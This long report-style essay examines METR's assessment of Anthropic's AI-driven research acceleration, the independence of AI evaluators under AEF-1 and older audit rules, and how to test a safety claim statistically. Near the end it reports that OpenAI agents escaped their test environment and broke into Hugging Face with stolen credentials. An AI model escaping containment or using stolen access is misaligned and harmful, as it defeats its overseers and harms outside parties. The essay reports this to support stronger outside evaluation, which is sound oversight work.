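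According to Brinsa, this was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project had been in a similar position. METR could catch a poor inference from Anthropic's figures much more easily than a mistake in the figures.

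### How much faster

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a particular bug in a program, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the institute that created FrontierMath, designed the original to combine results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, then tried other methods of analysis.

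| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. A composite index has no natural unit, so somebody has to decide how much harder the hardest tasks are than the easy ones. Recent progress looks fast if that gap is large and a new model solves the hardest tasks, but the same results look like steady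 progress if the gap is small. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data could not be used to choose among them.

The figure of 1.4 challenges the headline more directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic had also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

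METR had reasons to stay near 2 despite these doubts. The newest unreleased models kept to the faster trend, which made a lasting change more likely than a single jump, and the team had seen other evidence that it could not publish. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which eases the concern that an organisation that studies dangerous AI could have an interest in finding danger.

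Some news coverage omitted the qualifications. Scripps News (2026) said in the summary of its article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary mentioned neither the range nor the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) reported both in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and cautioned that the findings might not apply to more complicated work.

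### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's growing supply of computing power for training did not explain its speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In interviews, Anthropic's staff had no shared view of how much AI contributed, so METR could not simply have reported the company's answer. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

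METR also looked at informal polls on the company's internal Slack, where employees voted with emoji. On average, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it is compatible with a much smaller speedup in producing a better model. For example, if people's work and waiting for training runs each took half the time needed, making only the people's work 12 times as fast would make the whole process about 1.8 times as fast (1 divided by the sum of 0.5 and 0.5/12).

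Anthropic's public sentence was about the speed-up due to AI, so the 80% figure also matters in judging it. If the overall pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By that rough calculation, the speed-up due to AI was below a factor of 2 even in October. METR's assessment is therefore poor evidence that the public sentence was false, and the stronger complaint is still that Anthropic left its doubts out of that sentence.

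### Redactions

Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but it gave METR free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models. METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis.

A more important term of the arrangement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. At the top of its assessment, METR said that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe at all without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

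Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The Associated Press reported a post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

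This is a serious reason, because publishing instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if faster research is itself dangerous. But the same information is very valuable to Anthropic as long as its competitors lack it, so the company would want to withhold it even if it had no concern for safety. Only someone who has read the removed passages can judge whether each one needed to be removed. METR has read them, but it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It noted that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

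The redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. METR reported finding no clear bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. That may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, and Mowshowitz points out that the supporting analysis is missing. He wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and he wants Congress to demand the full version.

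METR reviewed a different section of the August report, on misaligned models, under stricter terms but with a better outcome. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but did not change any of their conclusions. However, this was a light review based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it contained fewer secrets. Anthropic had more to remove when METR saw more. A lack of redactions can therefore mean only that the evaluator had little access, and a heavily redacted report may rest on much better evidence.

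### A job under discussion and a share sale

METR also disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic, which is a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. An evaluator discussing a job there does not yet depend on the company financially, but may soon.

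METR's conclusions do not look like an attempt to please Anthropic. The team criticised the company's wording, thought it might have crossed its own threshold, and announced the redactions in its opening lines. But the team was small, and one member's interest could still have affected judgements such as the 80% figure or the choice of a speed-up of about 2 when the analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The disclosure is a reason to be careful with those judgements, but readers can't learn from it whether the job talks changed any of them.

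Anthropic filed its prospectus while METR was still working, and METR published its report two weeks before the share sale. Anthropic therefore had a financial interest in what it removed from this outside report on its research, since investors were valuing the company at the same time.

It is unclear which way the sale would have pushed the company. Evidence that AI had doubled the pace of research might have attracted investors who wanted faster products and worried those who feared regulation. Nothing public suggests that the sale influenced the redactions, though outsiders would have little chance of detecting such influence. Publishing before the sale at least let investors read METR's conclusions before they bought.

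### What readers could check

Readers can check little of the main estimate. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models are public, but Mowshowitz notes that those models alone fit a different explanation, that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. METR published the range, so readers can also see that its answer depends heavily on its assumptions.

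Readers have to take the rest on trust. They rely on Anthropic to have given METR accurate and complete records, and on METR to have read the removed evidence correctly. METR itself wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. The figure of 1.97, for example, comes from METR's arithmetic on numbers in a private report, so nobody else can repeat the calculation.

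Even so, the public learned from the check that Anthropic privately thought the true figure might be higher than its public statement about a factor of 2 suggested. Readers also got an outside opinion, which they would otherwise have lacked, on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit, because it was not obliged to invite the study and could have removed the comparison with its private report, but left it in. Mowshowitz noted in August that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the risk report but had not.

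The check was also slow. METR's finding about the threshold concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and it became public 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, with a system card that put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

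## What must an evaluator do to count as independent, and do today's evaluators meet the test?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment in autumn 2026, but it used the company's models for free, and one of its evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic. Whether METR was independent depends on how independence is defined. The definition will soon matter more, because California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory (LAist, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). If the law defined independence too loosely, a company could meet an audit requirement by hiring an evaluator it partly owned.

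Evaluators have written their own definition of independence, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's authors; they work for Transluce, METR and the evaluator SecureBio respectively.

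Evaluators therefore wrote the rules that readers are supposed to judge them by, much as developers write their own safety frameworks. This is a good reason to compare the evaluators' rules with those of older professions, though it does not make the rules lax.

### What AEF-1 requires

An evaluator applies AEF-1 to each evaluation separately, filling in a checklist each time, so an organisation can meet the standard in one report but not in the next.

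Under Section 2.2, the "system provider", meaning the developer, must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This excludes a subsidiary or a body whose directors the developer appoints, but not every evaluator that a developer pays, since a customer can pay an organisation without controlling it.

Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, which leaves them a lot of freedom. METR and Transluce both helped write the standard, yet METR refuses donations from the staff of leading AI companies, while Transluce received more than a third of its 2025 revenue from them.

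Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". It must disclose any stake that the developer's competitors hold in it, as well as direct shareholdings, including those of a staff member's spouse or dependant. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator can have such ties and still comply, as long as it discloses them.

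AEF-1 also protects the evaluator's editorial control, which Adan and colleagues call "analytic autonomy". Under the standard, the evaluator decides the scope of the work, the methods and how to present the results. An evaluator also needs enough access, computing power and time to explore, because without them it could have little to report even with full editorial control.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out stricter conditions for embedded evaluators in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern such evaluators or have "other significant commercial business with them". Evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Developers could redact a report only for a limited time, and only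 to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic did not meet the letter's conditions. Anthropic did not use its right to veto the October review, but having that right was incompatible with full editorial control. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. The redaction right that METR disclosed in its November assessment was also much broader than the letter allows. Many of the redactions may still have met the letter's conditions, because trade secrets are a form of intellectual property.

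### Rules in older professions

Auditors of American companies follow a federal regulation, 17 CFR 210.2-01. Under its general test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt the auditor's ability to judge impartially. The regulation also lists ties that always disqualify an auditor, such as owning shares in the client.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, sorts them into three types. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying or using the things it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit of a company and inspects only for that company. A Type C body also belongs to an organisation involved with the product, but it can inspect for outsiders if safeguards separate its inspections from the product work. A developer's internal test team could be a legitimate Type B body,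 since the standard allows in-house inspection as long as nobody presents it as Type A.

The EU AI Act has rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems. Medical journals mostly rely on a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE).

| Rules | What they ban | What they require people to disclose | How far back they look |
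|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Control of the evaluator by the developer | Potential conflicts, including certain shareholdings and current jobs | No period in the question on jobs |
| US auditors | Shares in the client, fees that depend on the result, many kinds of consulting for the client | Fees, to the public; other relevant ties, to the client's audit committee | Former client staff cannot audit the years they worked there; an auditor must usually wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client |
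| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Involvement in the design, manufacture, supply or use of the items inspected | Nothing to the public, but the body must show how it handles risks to its impartiality | No fixed period |
| EU notified bodies | Dependence on the maker or its competitors; design work and consultancy | Nothing to the public, but the body must document its safeguards | No fixed period |
| Medical journals (ICMJE form) | Nothing automatically, though an editor can reject the paper | Payments, shares and other relevant ties | 36 months, with no limit for support of the study itself |

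AEF-1 is closest to the medical journals' approach, since it bans little and relies on disclosure. But unlike the journals, it sets no fixed period for which past ties must be disclosed. AI evaluators also usually publish their own reports, without an outside editor who can reject them as a journal's editor can.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weaker protection than it seems. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers who earned more if the estimates were high suggested about $20 on average. When they also had to disclose this incentive, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt the warning freed them to exaggerate. The people they advised discounted the advice, but by too little.

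Evaluators, unlike laboratory volunteers, have reputations to protect, and later experiments by Loewenstein and Sunita Sah found that having to disclose a conflict can lead advisers to avoid it. But a reader who learns that an evaluator was discussing a job with the developer can't tell how much to adjust the findings. The American auditing profession's ethics standards spare investors this problem by requiring an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to report it and leave the engagement until the talks are over.

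METR's own policy includes a test like the one for auditors. Staff are to write down a conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment" after reading it, according to Bak-Coleman, who quotes the policy. The test is good, but METR applies it to itself, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish an auditor who gets the answer wrong. The Forum acknowledges in its letter that conditions for evaluators still need to be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

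European officials may eventually define independence with legal force. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications the outside evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice should have and how independent they should be.

### Objections to AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. People involved in the project had pointed to the standard in response to an earlier essay that questioned how independent the Forum's members were. Bak-Coleman found the standard "full of loopholes". He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister, gets his funding from the charity of a man who invested in that developer, and receives a generous job offer from the developer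 while evaluating it. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

The word "specific" matters because section 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and an honest evaluator would report the job offer under it. METR did disclose the job talks at Anthropic, although it correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. But the general requirement fails when an evaluator doesn't recognise a conflict or would prefer not to, and a precise question is most useful in those cases.

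**Recent jobs and pending offers.** As Bak-Coleman points out, the question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. Someone who left last month, or starts next month, can answer "No". The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The gap would be easy to close by asking whether anyone on the team has worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer or its rivals in the past three or four years.

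**Competitors.** Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but does not mention its rivals. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching that section, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the maker's competitors. When American heart associations write treatment guidelines, they let an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. The Forum's letter would mostly close this gap by barring any frontier company from owning or governing an embedded evaluator.

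**Relatives.** AEF-1's specific questions cover shares held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, but not those held by the sister in Bak-Coleman's example. Auditing rules go further. Under *ET Section 100* from PCAOB, the body that oversees American auditors, a firm's independence is impaired if someone on the audit team has a close relative in a key position at the client, or one with a financial interest in the client that is material to the relative and known to the auditor. It is sensible to require knowledge only for the financial interest, because auditors can't be expected to track a brother's share purchases but would usually know if he were a director of the client.

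An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to study the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Adan and colleagues cite the scholar Meredith Whittaker's argument that dependence on industry resources creates this pressure even if nobody censors the work. Disclosure hardly helps, because nearly every evaluator of unreleased models would have to report the same conflict each time.

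A contract can reduce the pressure on an evaluator during a single review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before the work begins, so that a developer cannot cut off an evaluator who has found something worrying. The developer can still choose not to invite that evaluator back. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but no evaluator can provide those safeguards alone.

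**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman also objects that a donor can own shares in a developer without the evaluator disclosing them. The specific questions cover shares in the evaluator and the holdings of its staff and their immediate families. They don't cover a donor's portfolio, so an evaluator would have to decide for itself whether that was a "potential conflict" under the general clause.

Bak-Coleman's complaints about the checklist are therefore justified, but the standard as a whole has fewer gaps than the essay suggests. The essay also notes that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and that about a third cite the authors' own work. That may explain why the standard lacks a look-back period, a common rule that medical editors adopted long ago.

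### Payment, donations and free tokens

METR has not accepted money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from grants and private donations, with a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Free tokens for an evaluation are a normal part of access, just as a car maker would lend a car to a crash-test laboratory. Tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. Adan and colleagues say this kind of support gives an evaluator only partial control of its resources, since the provider can withdraw it, whereas they treat philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own for as long as they last. METR could replace free tokens with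 paid ones, so losing them would hurt less than losing access to unreleased models. Publishing the tokens' value with each report would let readers judge the size of the favour.

Transluce accepts money from AI developers' employees and discloses it, rather than refusing it. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. The employees' money was all unrestricted, and none of Transluce's revenue came from the companies themselves. The policy rules out any funding that would give a donor editorial control.

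These donors could not control Transluce's findings, but if the Anthropic employees all stopped giving, Transluce would have to raise its other revenue by almost half to replace their donations (0.32 divided by 0.68). They might well keep giving after a critical report, since people who fund a watchdog often want it to be critical. But many of them probably own shares in Anthropic, so they have a financial interest in its reputation. The company's share sale could also increase employees' donations to Transluce and other evaluators.

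The 38% may also understate Transluce's reliance on people who made their money at developers. Transluce counts a donor as a developer employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift. Someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a month later would not be counted. METR's ban is similarly limited because it covers employees but not all shareholders.

Transluce's rules are nevertheless more informative than most. It holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a job at a developer, or a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that company's systems. A spouse's or dependant's financial interest counts too. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but it allows them if both it and the developer disclose the payment. It also discloses free computing credits in any research that uses them.

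In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, advocates fair compensation for evaluators and an industry modelled on larger, well-established ones. Company auditors, Type A inspection bodies and notified bodies can all charge the companies they check and still count as independent. But those systems also ban other ties and have someone else oversee the evaluators, safeguards that AI evaluators mostly lack.

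### What the donors own

In an earlier essay, Bak-Coleman makes the broader charge that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. Readers can check some of this in the companies' own documents. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt among the other investors.

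Two of those investors are connected to METR's funding. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, as a supporter. It also lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main contributor has been Tallinn. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares in 2024, according to court filings in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but that is not evidence about what METR's individual donors own.

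These documents prove that the investments took place, but not how many shares the investors still have or that any donor has tried to influence an evaluation. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer removes the donor's personal gain, but it can make the charity's budget depend on the developer's share price. An evaluator that relied on that charity would then have more to lose from a fall in the share price than if the donor had kept the shares.

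The direction of the resulting bias is not obvious. Many of these donors fund evaluators because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they may welcome alarming results, but those with large shareholdings gain from reassuring ones. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to oil companies' investors paying for environmental watchdogs, though those investors did not generally think that oil might cause human extinction. The comparison still applies to public trust, because an outsider who learns that an evaluator's donors invested in the company has reason to want more proof, whatever the donors believe.

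### Evaluators with other business

Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, has ties to two competing developers. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round, led by Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still has, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

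Anthropic's shareholding in Goodfire is too small to give it control, but a finding that embarrasses OpenAI could still help Anthropic. Goodfire also has a commercial reason to please OpenAI, which decides whether to invite it back. These two pressures may not cancel out, so readers need to know about both. Under the EU's rules for notified bodies, Goodfire would probably have to show that it was independent of both companies.

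Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. The organisations it named in October 2026 were METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture, a consulting company with annual revenue of around $70 billion, is far too large to depend financially on Anthropic. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to sell AI services to businesses. As part of it, Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude.

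Accenture sells Claude-based services to its clients, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. The American rule for auditors is stricter and bars direct business relationships with a client, apart from ordinary purchases. Accenture would suffer commercially if its own evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, though it may do careful work and has skills that a small non-profit lacks. Anthropic's criteria address whether an evaluator depends on Anthropic, and they would be stronger if they also covered how much business the two do together.

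Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Google, Amazon and Nvidia invested in Hugging Face in 2023 and have also invested in Anthropic, which competes with Google. Because the same few companies in the industry own parts of one another, an evaluator with commercial investors will often have some link to the company it evaluates or to a rival.

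Non-profit evaluators can also sell products. Transluce offers Docent, a program for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and its policy allows it to accept money from developers for both products and evaluations. It reported no such revenue in 2025. If a developer became a major customer for Docent, Transluce could meet section 2.2 of AEF-1 and still breach the Forum's letter, which Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed.

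### People who change sides

Many evaluators used to work for developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Hedley then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman also points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems.

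The more telling cases involve people who worked on particular evaluations. According to Bak-Coleman, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI manipulating people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Auditors treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence in itself, because people are reluctant to find that they missed something. That concern is weaker here because the two pieces of work covered different subjects, but a reader of the later report would still want to know about the earlier job.

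Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI after warning that its research team was turning into an advocacy arm, now works at METR. Bak-Coleman notes that METR credited him in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, in which it evaluated OpenAI among others, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. The checklist covers only current jobs, so METR was not specifically asked about past ones.

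A past job can bias an evaluator for or against the company. Former employees may still own shares and have friends there, or they may have left angry. Shares are usually the clearer problem, because their value depends on the company's success and the owner can sell them. For a former employee without shares, the main concern is loyalty or resentment, which is harder to measure and fades at an unpredictable rate.

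An evaluator's hope of a future job at a developer is more worrying than a past job there, because the developer can still decide whether to hire them. METR tries to reduce the temptation by paying base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its recruitment page. But those labs can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot, and at a fast-growing developer the shares can be worth far more than the salary.

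### Government evaluators

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and American law is stricter about their job negotiations than AEF-1 is. A federal official who is negotiating a job with a company commits a crime by taking part in a matter that affects the company's finances, unless the government grants a waiver. A CAISI evaluator discussing a job at Anthropic would have to stop working on that company's models. Federal ethics rules also generally bar officials from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises an exception.

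CAISI's leadership shows the drawback of such rules. The government briefly appointed a former Anthropic researcher to lead the centre. A director straight from Anthropic understands advanced models better than almost any career official, but would normally have to leave decisions about Anthropic, one of the most important developers, to somebody else. Moves from government to developers are just as common a concern. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, left the government in early 2025 and then joined Anthropic.

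Britain's AISI has also recruited from developers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at OpenAI. AISI's published findings have been uncomfortable for the companies, which suggests that hiring from industry need not make an evaluator timid. AISI also helps fund METR, so METR depends partly on a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. This tie is weaker than a payment from a developer, but it means that when METR and AISI agree, their findings don't come from two fully separate sources.

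Some government evaluators lack independence for a more practical reason, which is that other institutes run the models in the tests they join. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Singapore and Britain led the work. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran a model. Kenyan staff got credit as co-authors, but co-authorship does not enable them to repeat the test or challenge the result.

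The same study looked at twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, the researchers coded the cases from documents, and most of the projects had far less money than METR. But METR's position at Anthropic was similar in that it chose its own methods of analysis while the company controlled the records and the models. An evaluator with no financial conflict can still need the developer's help to finish an evaluation.

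### Can a small field afford stricter rules?

A strict ban on past ties would exclude most of the few people who know how developers train and test their most advanced models, because most of them learned it by working there. A former employee is more likely to notice that a test was too easy, or to know which internal records to ask for. An evaluator that hired only people with no history in the industry would have fewer conflicts of interest but might miss more problems.

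But none of the rules in the table bans everyone who once worked for the company under review. Auditing rules let a client's former employee join the audit firm but bar that person from auditing the years they worked for the client. Medical journals ask researchers to disclose ties from the past three years and leave editors and readers to judge them. Bak-Coleman's main demand about past jobs is also for disclosure, since the policies he cites as models require it for recent ties. Adding a disclosure question to a checklist would not exclude any experts.

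Temporary recusal would be a greater loss in AI than in accounting. Developers release several generations of models in a year, so a former employee's inside knowledge might be out of date by the time a year-long recusal ended. During that year, the person could still evaluate other developers if they had sold their shares in their former employer. Otherwise they would be judging competitors of a company they partly owned. A rule on shares therefore matters more than a rule on employment history. It is also easier to apply, because a shareholding has a definite size.

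The small-field argument also depends on how many evaluators would be affected. Bak-Coleman's map of connections cannot settle that because it includes only people with ties. METR lists about two dozen technical staff, and its Anthropic assessment took only two or three people's time. An organisation of that size can often replace one person at the start of a project. Replacing someone halfway through is harder, because the newcomer would need to be cleared for access and would lack weeks of accumulated knowledge.

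Job talks are the easiest conflict to prevent, because neither side has to start them during an evaluation. An embedded assessment lasts weeks or months, and a developer that valued the result could agree in the contract not to recruit anyone working on the assessment until some months after publication. An evaluator who received an offer anyway would have to leave the project, as an auditor would, but could still take the job later. People who had worked in the industry could still be evaluators under this rule.

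## What would an outside check of a safety claim have to involve?

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest needs enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Suppose a developer tells its customers that "severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses". A hospital or a bank would want a claim like this, which is more precise than most of what developers publish.

### Making the claim testable

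As worded, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because the developer could decide what "severe", "failure" and "use" mean after seeing the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and that the claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. To meet that definition, the developer would have to say, for example, that deleting a customer's files is severe and a rude answer is not. It would also have to name the model version, the customers and the period.

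The word "use" needs the most careful definition. An AI agent might make a severe mistake at one step in 10,000. If each step counts as a use, the agent is well within the promised limit of one in 1,000. But if a use is a whole task of 50 steps, about one use in 200 includes a severe mistake, which is five times the limit. Both figures are accurate, and a developer would prefer to advertise the lower one.

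The evaluator and developer should agree on these definitions before either looks at new results. Two people should also grade the same old transcripts separately. If they often disagree about which failures are severe, a measured rate of 1 severe failure in 1,000 is unreliable.

### Checking the model and the records

Next, the evaluator has to confirm that the model it tests is the one customers use. A product combines a model with instructions, tools and filters, and the developer can change any of them without changing the product's name. The developer may also send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. An evaluator with access to the company's servers can compare a fingerprint of the tested model's files with those in use, then check the logs for later changes. Without that access, it can only ask the tested model and the product the same questions and compare the answers,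 which would probably reveal a different model but could miss a small adjustment.

Some of the most serious failures happen before a model has customers. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face with stolen login details. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer making a safety claim about a model's uses should therefore specify whether the claim covers its own use of the model.

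The evaluator then needs the raw results of every test the company ran for this kind of failure, including tests that it abandoned or never published. Otherwise the developer could run 20 tests and hand over the one that went well. The company's list of tests may be incomplete, but the evaluator can check it against records of what ran on the company's machines, since thousands of test runs use a lot of computing power. The evaluator should also choose which transcripts to read, because a developer's selection could be unrepresentative, even unintentionally.

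### Why it takes 3,000 clean trials

Once the definitions are fixed, the evaluator can run its own trials. If a model fails severely in a share *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no severe failures in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of missing that failure rate by chance, so they choose *n* so that (1 − *p*)^*n* is 0.05. When *p* is small, this gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

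Under the statistical rule of three, an evaluator who runs *n* trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 uses, the evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula). A thousand trials would be too few, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through them without a failure.

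An honest developer could also easily fail this test. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses satisfies the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. One or two failures would neither prove the claim nor show it to be false. Seven or more would be strong evidence against it, because a model at the limit would fail that many times in only about 3% of such tests.

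An evaluator can allow for a few failures by planning a bigger test. It would need about 4,700 trials to support the claim with one failure, and about 6,300 with two. But it has to choose the number of trials in advance. If the developer can repeat batches of 3,000 until one has no failures, a model whose failure rate is right at the claimed limit has about an even chance of producing such a batch within 14 attempts.

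The people or programs that grade the trials make mistakes too. If they miss one severe failure in five, the evaluator needs 3,750 apparently clean trials instead of 3,000 (3,000 divided by 0.8).

### Test cases that resemble real use

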